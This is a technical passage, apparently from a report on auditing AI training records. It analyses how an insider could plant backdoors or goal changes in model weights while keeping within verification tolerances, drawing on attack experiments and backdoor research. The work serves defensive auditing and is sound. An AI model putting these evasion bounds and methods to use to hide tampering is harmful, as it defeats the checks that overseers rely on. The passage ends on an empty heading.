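Data forging falsifies the record of how a model was trained without changing the model itself. An insider who wants to change the model's behaviour has to alter its weights, and *OVIG* contains the most direct test so far of whether such changes can stay within the tolerance. Su and colleagues measured the noise by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They then looked for the strongest targeted change that a given tolerance would allow in three models: the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. For each model, they chose 100 inputs that it handled correctly and counted how often a permitted change switched the answer to a chosen wrong one.

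With a fixed Euclidean tolerance, as in proof-of-learning, the share of successful changes depended on the model and on the number of steps that the auditor replayed before comparing weights:

| Steps replayed | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 4% | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 13% |
| 400 | 100% | 11% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

A longer segment needs a wider tolerance, and a larger change then fits within that tolerance. For Qwen3-4B, segment length determined whether the protection was complete or absent. Comparing the weights after every step would have protected the language model in this test, but not the image classifier.

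Su and colleagues blame part of the problem on using a single distance, which can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. They propose comparing gradients instead. After replaying a segment, the auditor computes the gradient at the trainer's weights and at their own, using the same batch, and takes the difference for each weight. The auditor then sorts these differences by size and checks them at 23 points, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. The trainer fails if the difference at any point is more than three times the largest seen there in honest replays. The auditor repeats the check with the differences expressed as a proportion of the gradient. No targeted change succeeded against this test for any of the three models or any segment length.

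The inputs were unusually easy targets. From 10,000 examples, Su and colleagues kept those that the model answered correctly and chose the 100 on which it was closest to giving another answer. Success therefore meant changing an answer the model only narrowly favored, which is far less than planting a backdoor. Such easy targets make the fixed tolerance's failures less alarming and the gradient test's result more impressive. But the researchers tried only one family of targeted changes, and varied only the strength of each change to fit the tolerance. An insider who also adapted the direction of the change to the test might do better.

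### How many steps to check

To save computation, auditors would like to check only a sample of the steps. Suppose 1% of them break the tolerance and the auditor picks steps at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a good step, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor checks 300 at random, the auditor will miss every bad step about 4.9% of the time. This figure barely depends on the length of the run, provided it has many more than 300 steps. If only 0.1% of the steps are bad, the same assurance takes about 3,000 checks. If a run of 78,000 steps has a single bad one, 300 checks have a 0.4% chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a trainer who cheats throughout the run, but not someone who edits the weights once.

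Jia and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the auditor check the largest movements in each epoch. Fang and colleagues point out that checking a sample can verify the whole run only if an invalid step anywhere in the run guarantees an invalid step in the sample. Nobody knows how to choose a small sample with this property. The largest movements don't have it, because a dishonest trainer can influence which steps those are. When Fang and colleagues tested a forged record against an auditor who checked the five largest movements per epoch, all five were valid every time, so the auditor found none of the invalid steps.

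A random sample avoids this problem if the trainer cannot predict it. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the trainer first publishes a hash that commits it to all the checkpoints, and the segments to check are then picked with a fresh random number. They suggest checking 5% or 10% of the segments and deterring cheats with a deposit that the trainer loses if a check fails. This may work against a company that cuts corners to save money, but an insider working for a foreign service may not care whether the employer loses its deposit. A 5% sample also has a 95% chance of missing a single altered segment.

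The chance of a false alarm also grows as the auditor checks more steps. If an honest step has a 0.1% chance of failing, and false alarms are independent, an honest trainer has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. In proof-of-learning, one failure is enough to reject the whole record. To cut that risk to 1%, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 30,000 per check, which means raising δ and leaving more room for tampering.

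When Su and colleagues set the limits of their gradient test at the largest differences seen in 100 honest steps, up to 0.433% of later honest steps fell outside them. At that rate, an honest trainer would fail at least one of 300 independent checks 73% of the time. This is a good reason to multiply the limits by three, as their final test does. With the wider limits, most of their trials had no false alarms, though 1.1% of honest segments failed when they used limits from one dataset to check training on another.

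All these calculations concern steps that break the tolerance. If an insider keeps every change inside it, replaying all 78,000 steps will reveal no more than replaying 300. Alimoğlu measured this effect in language models, using 29 fabricated answers that addressed the right question. He compared each with five fresh answers from the real model and used the median distance. With the fixed threshold, 27 of the 29 passed. Running the model more often did not help, because it gave a more precise estimate of a distance that was already below the threshold.

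Alimoğlu set a separate threshold for each answer, based on how much the model's own answers to that question varied. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and missed ten, without rejecting any honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught nine. The method used five fresh answers per question to get this result; with only three, it rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. Rounding noise in training is a different kind of variation, so these numbers don't carry over, but they suggest that an auditor with computing power to spare may do better to replay the same segment on several chips, and fit the tolerance to the noise in that segment, than to check more segments against a single loose δ.

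## How much can a targeted change of permitted size do?

A targeted change can affect a model's behaviour far more than rounding noise of the same length, because all of it can point in the direction that matters for that behaviour. Simple calculus gives an upper bound on the effect of a single short change. The bound is much looser over a whole training run, because an auditor who uses segment replay may accept tens of thousands of such changes in a row.

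### Targeted and random changes of the same length

To calculate the effect of a change, we need a score for the model's behaviour. A classifier or language model computes a number called a logit for every possible answer, and its first choice is the answer with the highest logit. A convenient score is the logit of the answer the insider wants minus the logit of the model's current first choice. This score starts below zero, and the model's first choice switches when the score rises above zero.

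Write s(w) for the score of a model with weights w, and Δ for a change to those weights that uses the whole tolerance and so has length δ. If the change is short enough,

s(w + Δ) ≈ s(w) + g · Δ

Here g is the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score rises with each weight. The product g · Δ multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of Δ and adds up the results. If g has length G and makes an angle φ with Δ, then

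g · Δ = G · δ · cos φ

A cosine is never more than 1, so a change of length δ can move the score by at most about Gδ. The change reaches that maximum when it points along the gradient.

We have no reason to expect rounding noise to point in that direction. For a model with d weights, the squared cosines of the angles between Δ and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. If Δ is equally likely to point anywhere, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so the typical size of a cosine is about 1/√d. Random noise of length δ therefore moves the score by only about Gδ/√d, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

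A targeted change can have √d times the effect of typical noise of the same length, where d is the number of weights in the model. VGGmini, the photograph classifier whose rounding errors Suliman and colleagues measured, has 5,742,986 weights, so the ratio is about 2,400. It is about 11,000 for the smallest GPT-2 and about 640,000 for the largest Llama 3 model. These figures are only rough because real rounding errors are not perfectly random in direction.

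### Why a large ratio may not matter

The size of the effect depends on G, although the ratio doesn't. If δ is 6 × 10⁻⁴, about VGGmini's largest one-step error in bfloat16, and G is 10, a targeted change can raise the score by 0.006, while typical noise moves it by 0.0000025. The targeted change's effect is 2,400 times as large, but neither will switch the answer unless the two leading answers are almost tied. To close a gap of 1 with a single change of this length, G would have to be about 1,700. For a gap of 8, it would have to be about 13,000.

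An auditor can compute G for a behaviour they already suspect, but not for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Planting a backdoor is also harder than switching one answer. It has to work on many inputs that contain the trigger, so the relevant gradient is an average over those inputs, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The insider also has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, which rules out some of the directions that would raise the score fastest. The largest effect on one input is therefore a high estimate of what a backdoor could achieve.

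The formula is an approximation because the gradient changes as the weights move. The next term in the expansion is at most ½λδ², where λ is the largest curvature of the score in any direction. This bound equals Gδ when λ = 2G/δ. For one permitted change, with a δ of 6 × 10⁻⁴, λ would have to be about 3,300 times G, so the approximation should usually hold. For a change of length 47, a λ of only 0.04 times G is enough, so the formula may be badly wrong. Replacing G with the largest gradient length within a distance δ of the original weights gives a strict limit.

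The estimate also depends on the choice of score. Suppose the score is the probability of an answer that the model gives one time in a million. The gradient of this probability is about a millionth of the gradient of the answer's logit, so the behaviour looks almost impossible to change. But if the logit rises by 5 and the other logits stay fixed, the probability grows about 148-fold, while the first-order formula applied to the probability predicts only a sixfold increase. An auditor measuring how close a model is to a rare behaviour should therefore use logits.

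### Direction matters in large language models

Experiments show that random and targeted changes affect models differently. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. When they added random noise, the scores stayed the same until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. Different random directions gave nearly identical results. They established with 99% confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, more than 90% of random directions do no damage to Qwen2.5-7B's safety score.

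They then searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights along it. All the scores collapsed at the smallest step they tried. An auditor therefore can't show that a tolerance is safe by adding random noise of length δ and finding that the model behaves as before, because the noise would almost certainly miss the few damaging directions.

An insider has little use for a change that wrecks every ability, because it is easy to notice. But Chen and colleagues also followed the direction in which ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples had moved Qwen2.5-7B. The model's safety score fell quickly along it, while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A change can therefore remove one property of a model and leave the rest intact, although a routine safety test would reveal this one.

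These changes were far larger than a one-step tolerance. Noise of 0.01 per weight is about 40,000 times VGGmini's bfloat16 error, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per weight when spread evenly. Even the smallest step tested in the most damaging direction destroyed the models, so the experiment doesn't show how small a harmful change can be.

Chen and colleagues also link the two kinds of direction mathematically, by considering a model whose weights receive random noise. If the noise is much larger than the insider's change, the noisy weights come from nearly the same distribution with or without the change. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ on each weight, a standard result is that a change of length δ can alter the probability of any outcome by at most

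2 · Φ(δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. For δ = 6 × 10⁻⁴ and σ = 0.01, the limit is 2.4 percentage points, however many weights the model has. It applies only to the noisy model, and only if the insider can't see the noise before choosing the change. The noise may also do damage of its own, since the models' coding ability survived less of it than their general knowledge did. For a change of length 47, the limit is 100 percentage points, which is no protection at all.

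### Adding up permitted changes

Changes of that length are possible in segment replay because every accepted change carries over into the next segment.

Fang and colleagues trained their ResNet-20 models for 200 epochs with batches of 128. With 50,000 training pictures, and counting the incomplete batch at the end of each epoch, this makes 391 steps per epoch and 78,200 in all. Suppose the auditor compares the weights after every step and accepts a distance of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴. An insider who uses the whole tolerance in the same direction every time can add changes with a total length of

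78,200 × 6 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 46.9

Independent errors of the same length mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

√78,200 × 6 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.17

The weight vector of a finished ResNet-20 has a length of 55.5. Over the whole run, changes made in the same direction add up to about 85% of this length, and independent errors add up to 0.3%. The insider can therefore move the weights about 280 times as far as noise does, and also has the advantage of aiming each change at a behaviour. If the first-order formula still held over the whole run, a score gap of 18 would require a G of only about 0.4, compared with 30,000 in a single step.

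Comparing δ with an honest training step also helps to judge the total. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, each step moves the weights by 0.01, so δ is 6% of a step. Over 78,200 steps, the insider would make the equivalent of about 4,700 full steps toward the hidden objective.

Rounding noise uses up part of the tolerance. If typical noise is 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the insider's change is at right angles to it, the change can be at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per step, and the total falls to 26. The calculation also combines figures from two small models. The tolerance comes from VGGmini, while the number of steps and the weight length come from ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights. If the rounding error per weight were the same in both, ResNet-20's tolerance would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and the total about 10. In FP32, Suliman and colleagues measured a largest one-step error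 of about 10⁻⁶, which would give a total of 0.08.

Accepted differences can add up to a large change. Fang and colleagues forged ownership records in which a chain of updates, each smaller than the tolerance, led from random initial weights to somebody else's finished model. The tolerance in these tests was 0.8% of the distance between independently trained models, so 125 accepted updates in a straight line could cover that distance. A relative tolerance stops this forgery, but an insider who makes normal-sized updates could still add a small sideways change to each.

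Comparing the weights less often may reduce the total. If honest errors are independent, the tolerance for a segment of k steps has to grow only with √k, while the number of segments falls in proportion to k:

| Steps per segment | Tolerance per segment | Number of segments | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 78,200 | 46.9 |
| 39 | 0.0037 | 2,005 | 7.5 |
| 391 | 0.012 | 200 | 2.4 |
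| 78,200 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

Longer segments may leave an insider less room over the whole run, even though Su and colleagues' targeted changes succeeded more often when the auditor replayed more steps before comparing. They tested what an insider could do within one segment, and a longer segment does leave more room there. If honest errors tend to point the same way, the tolerance has to grow in proportion to k, so the total stays at 46.9 however long the segments are. If training amplifies the errors, the total can be even larger.

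### What later training does to a change

The sum of 46.9 also assumes that each change stays in the weights exactly as the insider made it. In reality, later training steps shrink or enlarge it, as they do rounding errors. If the loss curves gently upwards in the direction of the change, with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the change already present by about 1 − ηh before the insider adds another δ. The total then levels off at

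δ / (ηh)

With δ = 6 × 10⁻⁴, η = 0.01 and h = 1, the limit is 0.06, which is nearly 800 times smaller than 46.9. The insider adds a change at every step, but training also undoes 1% of the accumulated change. If the loss is flat in that direction, training undoes none of it and the changes add up in full.

For a backdoor, the flat case may be the most realistic. If the trigger never appears in the recorded training data, the loss on that data may depend very little on how the model responds to the trigger, so training on it would do little to remove the backdoor. This is an argument from the formula, and an auditor would need experiments on real models to know how flat such directions are.

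Kwok and colleagues found that training can turn tiny early changes into large differences between the weights, but this doesn't show that training also amplifies the effect a tamperer intended. They tried random noise and a change along the gradient of an ordinary training batch, as if the network had taken an extra step. Neither was designed to produce a hidden behaviour. An early targeted change might grow a great deal and still lose its intended effect, because the network ends up in a different solution where the same weights do different things.

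This is less likely later in training. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied a lot between tasks. Fine-tuning and the last part of a run therefore deserve particular attention from an auditor. A change made at those stages has fewer steps in which to lose its effect, and a change at the last step has none.

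### What continuous replay changes

In continuous replay, a single residual at the end reflects all the insider's changes, including any effect later training had on them. The bottom row of the table shows the ideal case. The auditor accepts a distance of 0.17, so an insider whose changes add up to 46.9 exceeds the tolerance by a factor of about 280.

That row assumes that training doesn't amplify rounding errors. If honest runs finish about 39 apart, as the slightly changed copies did in one of Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, δ has to be larger than 39. With a δ of 45, a change at right angles to the noise could have a length of 22, and the insider could make it in one edit after the last step. Continuous replay can therefore be much safer than segment replay or hardly restrict the insider, depending on how much training amplifies rounding errors.

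Developers have some influence over how stable training is. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable in wider and shallower networks and when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining such settings helped further, but never removed the instability near initialisation. They judged stability largely by the loss barrier between the finished networks, so an auditor would also have to check that the distance between the weights shrinks.

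### Rounding small changes away

The number format of the stored weights can also limit what a small change does. With its seven bits for the digits, bfloat16 divides each range between two neighbouring powers of two into 128 equal intervals. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (0.0313), where the spacing is

2⁻⁶ / 128 = 2⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

If a weight already has a rounded value and somebody changes it by less than half the spacing between such values, rounding restores the old value. An insider who spreads a change of length 6 × 10⁻⁴ evenly over VGGmini's weights moves each one by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 1/490 of the spacing near 0.02, so rounding would remove the whole change.

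To survive rounding, the change would have to be concentrated in fewer weights. A change with a total length of 6 × 10⁻⁴ can move only 24 weights near 0.02 by one interval each, or about 6,000 weights near 0.001, where the spacing is finer. This restriction still rules out most possible changes, and the insider can no longer follow the gradient exactly.

The protection is much weaker when the insider can alter a more precise copy of the weights before rounding. Mixed-precision training usually keeps such a copy in FP32, because rounding would otherwise erase many legitimate updates too. FP32 numbers near 0.02 are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a change of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per weight is preserved and can accumulate from step to step.

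Suppose the trainer converts these weights to bfloat16 only at the end and, for simplicity, that they all lie near 0.02. Most of them round to the same value with or without the change. But about one in 490 lies so close to a rounding boundary that the change pushes it across, and its rounded value then moves by the full gap between adjacent bfloat16 values. On average, these rare large moves make up for the small ones that rounding removed. If the change follows the gradient, its expected effect on the score is still Gδ, because every remaining move is in the direction the insider chose.

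Honest rounding errors behave the same way. About 12,000 of VGGmini's weights would round differently in bfloat16, each by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the distance between the two models would grow from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to about 0.013. An auditor who compares the bfloat16 weights would therefore need a tolerance about 22 times larger than one who compares the FP32 copies. The auditor should ask for the FP32 weights and separately check that the released model is their correctly rounded version.

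### The nearest direct test

The closest experiment on changes hidden inside a carefully set tolerance concerns inference, the use of a finished model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a provider to run a model and wants to check the result on different hardware. The provider publishes hashes of the model's weights and sequence of operations, so it can't substitute another model unnoticed. But a dishonest provider could slightly alter the results of individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and blame the differences on rounding.

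Yao and colleagues set a separate tolerance for every operation and compared three ways of doing so. The most cautious is a worst-case bound, which assumes that every rounding error in a sum has the maximum size and the same sign. The error in a sum of n numbers is then at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. A probabilistic bound assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. It replaces n with 4√n and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,096 numbers, it is 16 times tighter than the worst-case bound.

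The tightest tolerances came from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded the distribution of differences in each operation's results. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

They then simulated an attacker who knew the model, the input and all the tolerances, and could alter many operations at once. The attacker tried to switch the model's answer to a chosen wrong one without breaking any tolerance. For each input, Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how far they trailed the right one, divided them into fifths, and picked a target from each. The ranges in the table cover the five groups:

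| Model | Measured tolerance, up to three times its original size | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The measured tolerances stopped every attack, even when Yao and colleagues tripled their width. They also caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs. The worst-case bounds are mathematically certain to accept every honest result, but they were far too loose to stop tampering. The attacker could stay within them and switch more than half of BERT-large's answers to targets in the closest group.

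The failed attacks also fit the first-order formula. In ResNet-152, the attacker reduced the gap between the right answer and the closest group of targets by an average of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.94 when the tolerances were one, two and three times their measured size. In Qwen3-8B, the average reductions were 0.77, 1.45 and 2.05, so they grew slightly less than in proportion to the tolerance.

However, the score gaps were large, and the figures imply that even the closest group of targets in Qwen3-8B started about 18 behind the leading choice on average. A language model chooses among a very large number of words and word fragments, so a random pick from the nearest fifth usually scores far below the runner-up. A shift of 0.77 could change the answer when the two leading choices are closer than that, but the experiment didn't focus on such cases. Yao and colleagues recognise this problem and propose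 a fixed rule for breaking ties when a tolerated difference could flip a choice. Su and colleagues' tests on training used the answers that were easiest to switch, which helps explain why targeted changes succeeded much more often there under a fixed Euclidean tolerance.

### Why these results do not settle the case for training

The attacker in *TAO* could choose new alterations for every input, but an insider who changes the weights has to use the same change for all inputs, which is harder. If a weight change kept every operation within the measured tolerances on a given input, it could do no more on that input than the best possible attack of the kind Yao and colleagues tried to find.

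But a change that fits a training tolerance may not fit the inference tolerances. When a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a change ΔW adds ΔW · x to the layer's output. The length of this addition is at most the length of ΔW times the length of x. Consider a layer with 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and 4,096 outputs. The input has length 64, so a weight change of length 6 × 10⁻⁴ can shift the output by up to 0.038. *TAO* reports typical differences between GPUs of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per number, or at most 0.00064 over all the outputs. The shift from the weight change could be 60 times as large.

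With a one-step training tolerance of 10⁻⁶, as in the FP32 measurements, the shift in the output would be at most a tenth of the typical inference noise. This makes the results from *TAO* more reassuring, but only for a single step. If an insider used the full tolerance in the same direction at each of 78,200 steps, the total change would be 0.08, which could shift the output by 5. Yao and colleagues found that numerical differences did not build up systematically as data passed through a model's layers. That is good evidence about one run of a finished model, but it may not hold for training, where each step starts from the result of the last and there can be tens of thousands of steps.

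Their argument about incentives doesn't apply here either. They expect a targeted attack to cost the provider much more than the customer pays, but that would not deter an insider who spends the employer's money.

Yao and colleagues suggest extending their method to training. The two parties would search the saved states for the first step where they disagree, then search that step for the operation that caused the disagreement. Their attack experiments cover only inference, so the experiments don't show how well this would work in training. If the search responds only to differences above the tolerance, it also doesn't solve the accumulation problem.

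## How large are the weight changes behind known backdoors and changes of goal?

The first-order formula limits what a short change can do, but it doesn't give the length that a working backdoor needs. Researchers have planted backdoors in finished models, and an auditor can compare the sizes of those changes with the tolerance. The comparison takes some work because proof-of-learning uses the total Euclidean distance, while the backdoor papers use various other measures. Some give the largest change to any single weight, some give the change as a percentage of the weight vector's length, and others only count how many weights changed.

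### Backdoors under a limit on each weight

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, started with trained classifiers and tested whether a backdoor could exist close to the original weights. They set a limit on how far any single weight could move. Then they measured how often the trigger produced the chosen answer, and how accurate the altered model was on ordinary inputs. They also reported the relative change:

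relative change = 100% × ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

Here w stands for the original weights and w′ for the altered ones.

They tested two small text classifiers, word-CNN and word-LSTM, on three tasks with two possible answers each. They also tested ResNet-20 and two deeper versions of it on photographs of ten kinds of object. A trigger with no effect would produce the chosen answer about 50% of the time on the text tasks and 10% of the time on the photographs. These are some of their results:

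| Model and task | Limit per weight | Accuracy before and after | Backdoor success | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-CNN, opinions | 0.001 | 88.2%, 84.3% | 59.4% | 0.06% |
| Word-CNN, opinions | 0.005 | 88.2%, 86.0% | 97.8% | 0.27% |
| Word-CNN, film reviews | 0.01 | 80.0%, 75.8% | 92.5% | 0.54% |
| Word-LSTM, film reviews | 0.01 | 80.8%, 77.6% | 99.2% | 2.34% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 91.5%, 86.8% | 18.1% | 1.76% |
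| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 91.5%, 87.3% | 90.6% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | none | 91.5%, 90.2% | 99.98% | 9.14% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 93.3%, 89.3% | 75.4% | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 93.3%, 92.0% | 99.9% | 5.65% |

For word-CNN, a weight change of 0.06% or 0.07% did little better than chance, while about 0.5% was enough for a success rate above 90% on all three tasks. The image classifiers needed 4.2% to 5.7% to reach the same rate. Garg and colleagues suspect they needed more because the backdoor had to redirect inputs from ten classes instead of two.

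These figures are the sizes of change at which one method succeeded, and a better method might need smaller changes. The ResNet-20 backdoor moved the weights more than twice as far with no limit as with a limit of 0.005, so backdoors made without trying to keep the change small are a poor guide to the minimum. Garg and colleagues also limited the change to each weight separately. Minimising the Euclidean distance instead might produce a shorter change that works equally well.

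ResNet-20 lost about four percentage points of accuracy with a limit of 0.005 on the weight changes, but only 1.3 points with no limit. An auditor who compares test scores as well as weights might notice the larger drop, so making a backdoor harder to detect in the weights can make it easier to detect in the model's performance.

Garg and colleagues don't report the total distance, but their limit on the change to each weight sets a ceiling on it. If none of a model's d weights moves by more than ε, the distance is at most ε√d. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so with a limit of 0.005 the distance is at most 2.6. Fang and colleagues measured a weight length of 55.5 for the same type of network, and 4.20% of that is 2.3, which is below the ceiling.

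The paper also suggests that rounding errors could conceal a backdoor, which is plausible when somebody converts a model to a much coarser number format. Judging by the reported figures, ResNet-20's largest weight was about 2.2. If an 8-bit format divides the range from −2.2 to 2.2 into 255 equal intervals, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.0086, which is more than the limit of 0.005. But the rounding differences in a replay are far smaller. VGGmini's one-step error in bfloat16 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, or 1/20,000 of that limit.

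### Backdoors written directly into the weights

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by editing the weights of finished models, without further training. They used four image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces) and four network architectures. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of inputs with the trigger and lowered the models' accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Hong and colleagues list a company insider as one of three possible attackers.

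Hong and colleagues describe their changes as larger than those of Garg and colleagues, but they give no average change per weight, relative change or total distance. They targeted 3% to 10% of the neurons, the network's basic units, in the fully connected layers, and kept the edited weights within the range already present in each layer.

A made-up example gives a rough idea of the distance. A neuron that reads every pixel of a small digit image has 784 incoming weights. If somebody changes each of them by 0.05, the distance is

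0.05 × √784 = 1.4

This is about 2,300 times a one-step tolerance of 6 × 10⁻⁴, although only one neuron has changed.

Hong and colleagues had reason to make large edits, because small ones are easier to destroy. They assumed that the victim has only the finished model and may add random noise to the weights or train the model further to destroy anything hidden in it. The handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time after the researchers added enough noise to reduce the model's accuracy by 5%.

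The edits were also hard to find by statistical tests. In the network where the researchers edited the largest share of the weights, each layer's distribution of weights still looked normal, and comparing it with the distribution in a clean model did not help much. A replay is more useful because it lets the auditor compare each weight with its own counterpart. Swapping two weights would leave the distribution unchanged but still add to the distance between the two models. Backdoors large enough to survive noise and further training may therefore be among the easiest to expose with a replay.

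Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a tool that finds every possible backdoor in a finished network. They suggest that the trainer should instead prove that the network came from the prescribed training. They mention proof-of-learning as a step towards this and hardware randomness as an obstacle.

### Why a few changed weights can mean a large distance

A paper may describe a change as small because it affects few weights. This says little about the Euclidean distance, which also depends on how far those weights move. If m weights change and r is the square root of their average squared change, the distance is

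‖Δ‖ = r · √m

A change of 0.1 to each of 1,000 weights has a length of 3.2. A change of 0.005 to each of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights has a length of 2.6, and a change of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to each of 7 billion weights has a length of 0.02. In these examples, the change that affects the fewest weights is the longest.

Papers on language models often use another measure, rank. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the rank of a change to it is the number of independent directions in which the change acts. A change of rank 1 is a single column of numbers b multiplied by a single row a:

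ΔW = s · b · aᵀ

A rank-one change to a weight matrix has the form s · abᵀ, where a and b are vectors and s is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, 10,000 numbers are enough to describe such a change, but it can alter all 25 million weights. Its Euclidean length is s · ‖a‖ · ‖b‖, which can be any size, so a low-rank change can be large.

### How little it takes to change a language model's general behaviour

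An evaluator has some chance of noticing a change of goal, such as a secret loyalty, without knowing a trigger. A backdoor and a change of goal may also need weight changes of different sizes. A backdoor has to make the model recognise the trigger and keep its behaviour the same on other inputs, while a change of goal may only have to shift the model's behaviour in the same direction on most inputs.

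The best evidence on general changes comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. In an early example, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Emergent misalignment is only a rough stand-in for an insider changing a model's goal, because the trainer doesn't choose most of the resulting behaviour.

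Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 change. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with about 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. Training adjusted only a small added component, called an adapter, and left the original weights fixed. The researchers asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the risky advice began.

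After only 40 examples of safe advice, most of the misalignment had gone, and a second round of risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

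A test on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, found no strong sign of the change. The model had become more likely to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but not much more likely to comply with harmful requests. An auditor who tests only for refusals could therefore miss a broad change in behaviour.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). It also notes that the measured amount of misalignment can change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could predict the model's alignment scores after the narrow training from its internal responses to the questions before it, which might help an evaluator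 choose which questions to ask.

Rao and colleagues don't give the Euclidean length of their rank-1 change. Their scaling factor was 256, so the change would be within a tolerance of 6 × 10⁻⁴ only if ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ were below 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. They show that a very simple change can alter a model's general behaviour, but not how short that change can be.

### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also changes a language model's general behaviour, by scoring the model's answers and making the ones that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of published models before and after this training, and also covers methods that learn from recorded preferences between answers.

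Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, counting differences of up to 10⁻⁵ as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates were sparse but had nearly full rank. The rank-1 change in Rao and colleagues' experiment was the opposite, since a rank-1 change can alter every weight in a matrix.

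Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Path Not Taken* that some of the sparsity comes from how developers store the weights. The models used bfloat16, where the gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight, so a fixed cut-off of 10⁻⁵ can overcount or undercount the changes. When they counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

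Many of the weights that looked unchanged had moved by less than bfloat16 can represent. Most of the sparsity disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate, and they cite other work that found the same when the weights were in FP32. An auditor who counts changed weights in the released bfloat16 model will therefore undercount the weights that training moved.

Besides rounding, the starting model apparently influences which weights visibly change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of visibly changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

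Mukherjee and colleagues don't report total distances, but their counts give a minimum. Every weight they counted as changed had moved by more than 10⁻⁵. In the sparsest update, which used a preference method called KTO on a model with about 7 billion weights, 4% of the weights changed. The distance was therefore at least

10⁻⁵ × √(0.04 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.17

The update that changed the largest share of weights came from training a mathematics model of similar size with a method called GRPO. It changed 31.5% of the weights, so the distance was at least 0.47. The true distances are probably much larger, because the smallest possible change to a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 is about twelve times the cut-off.

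### The sizes on one scale

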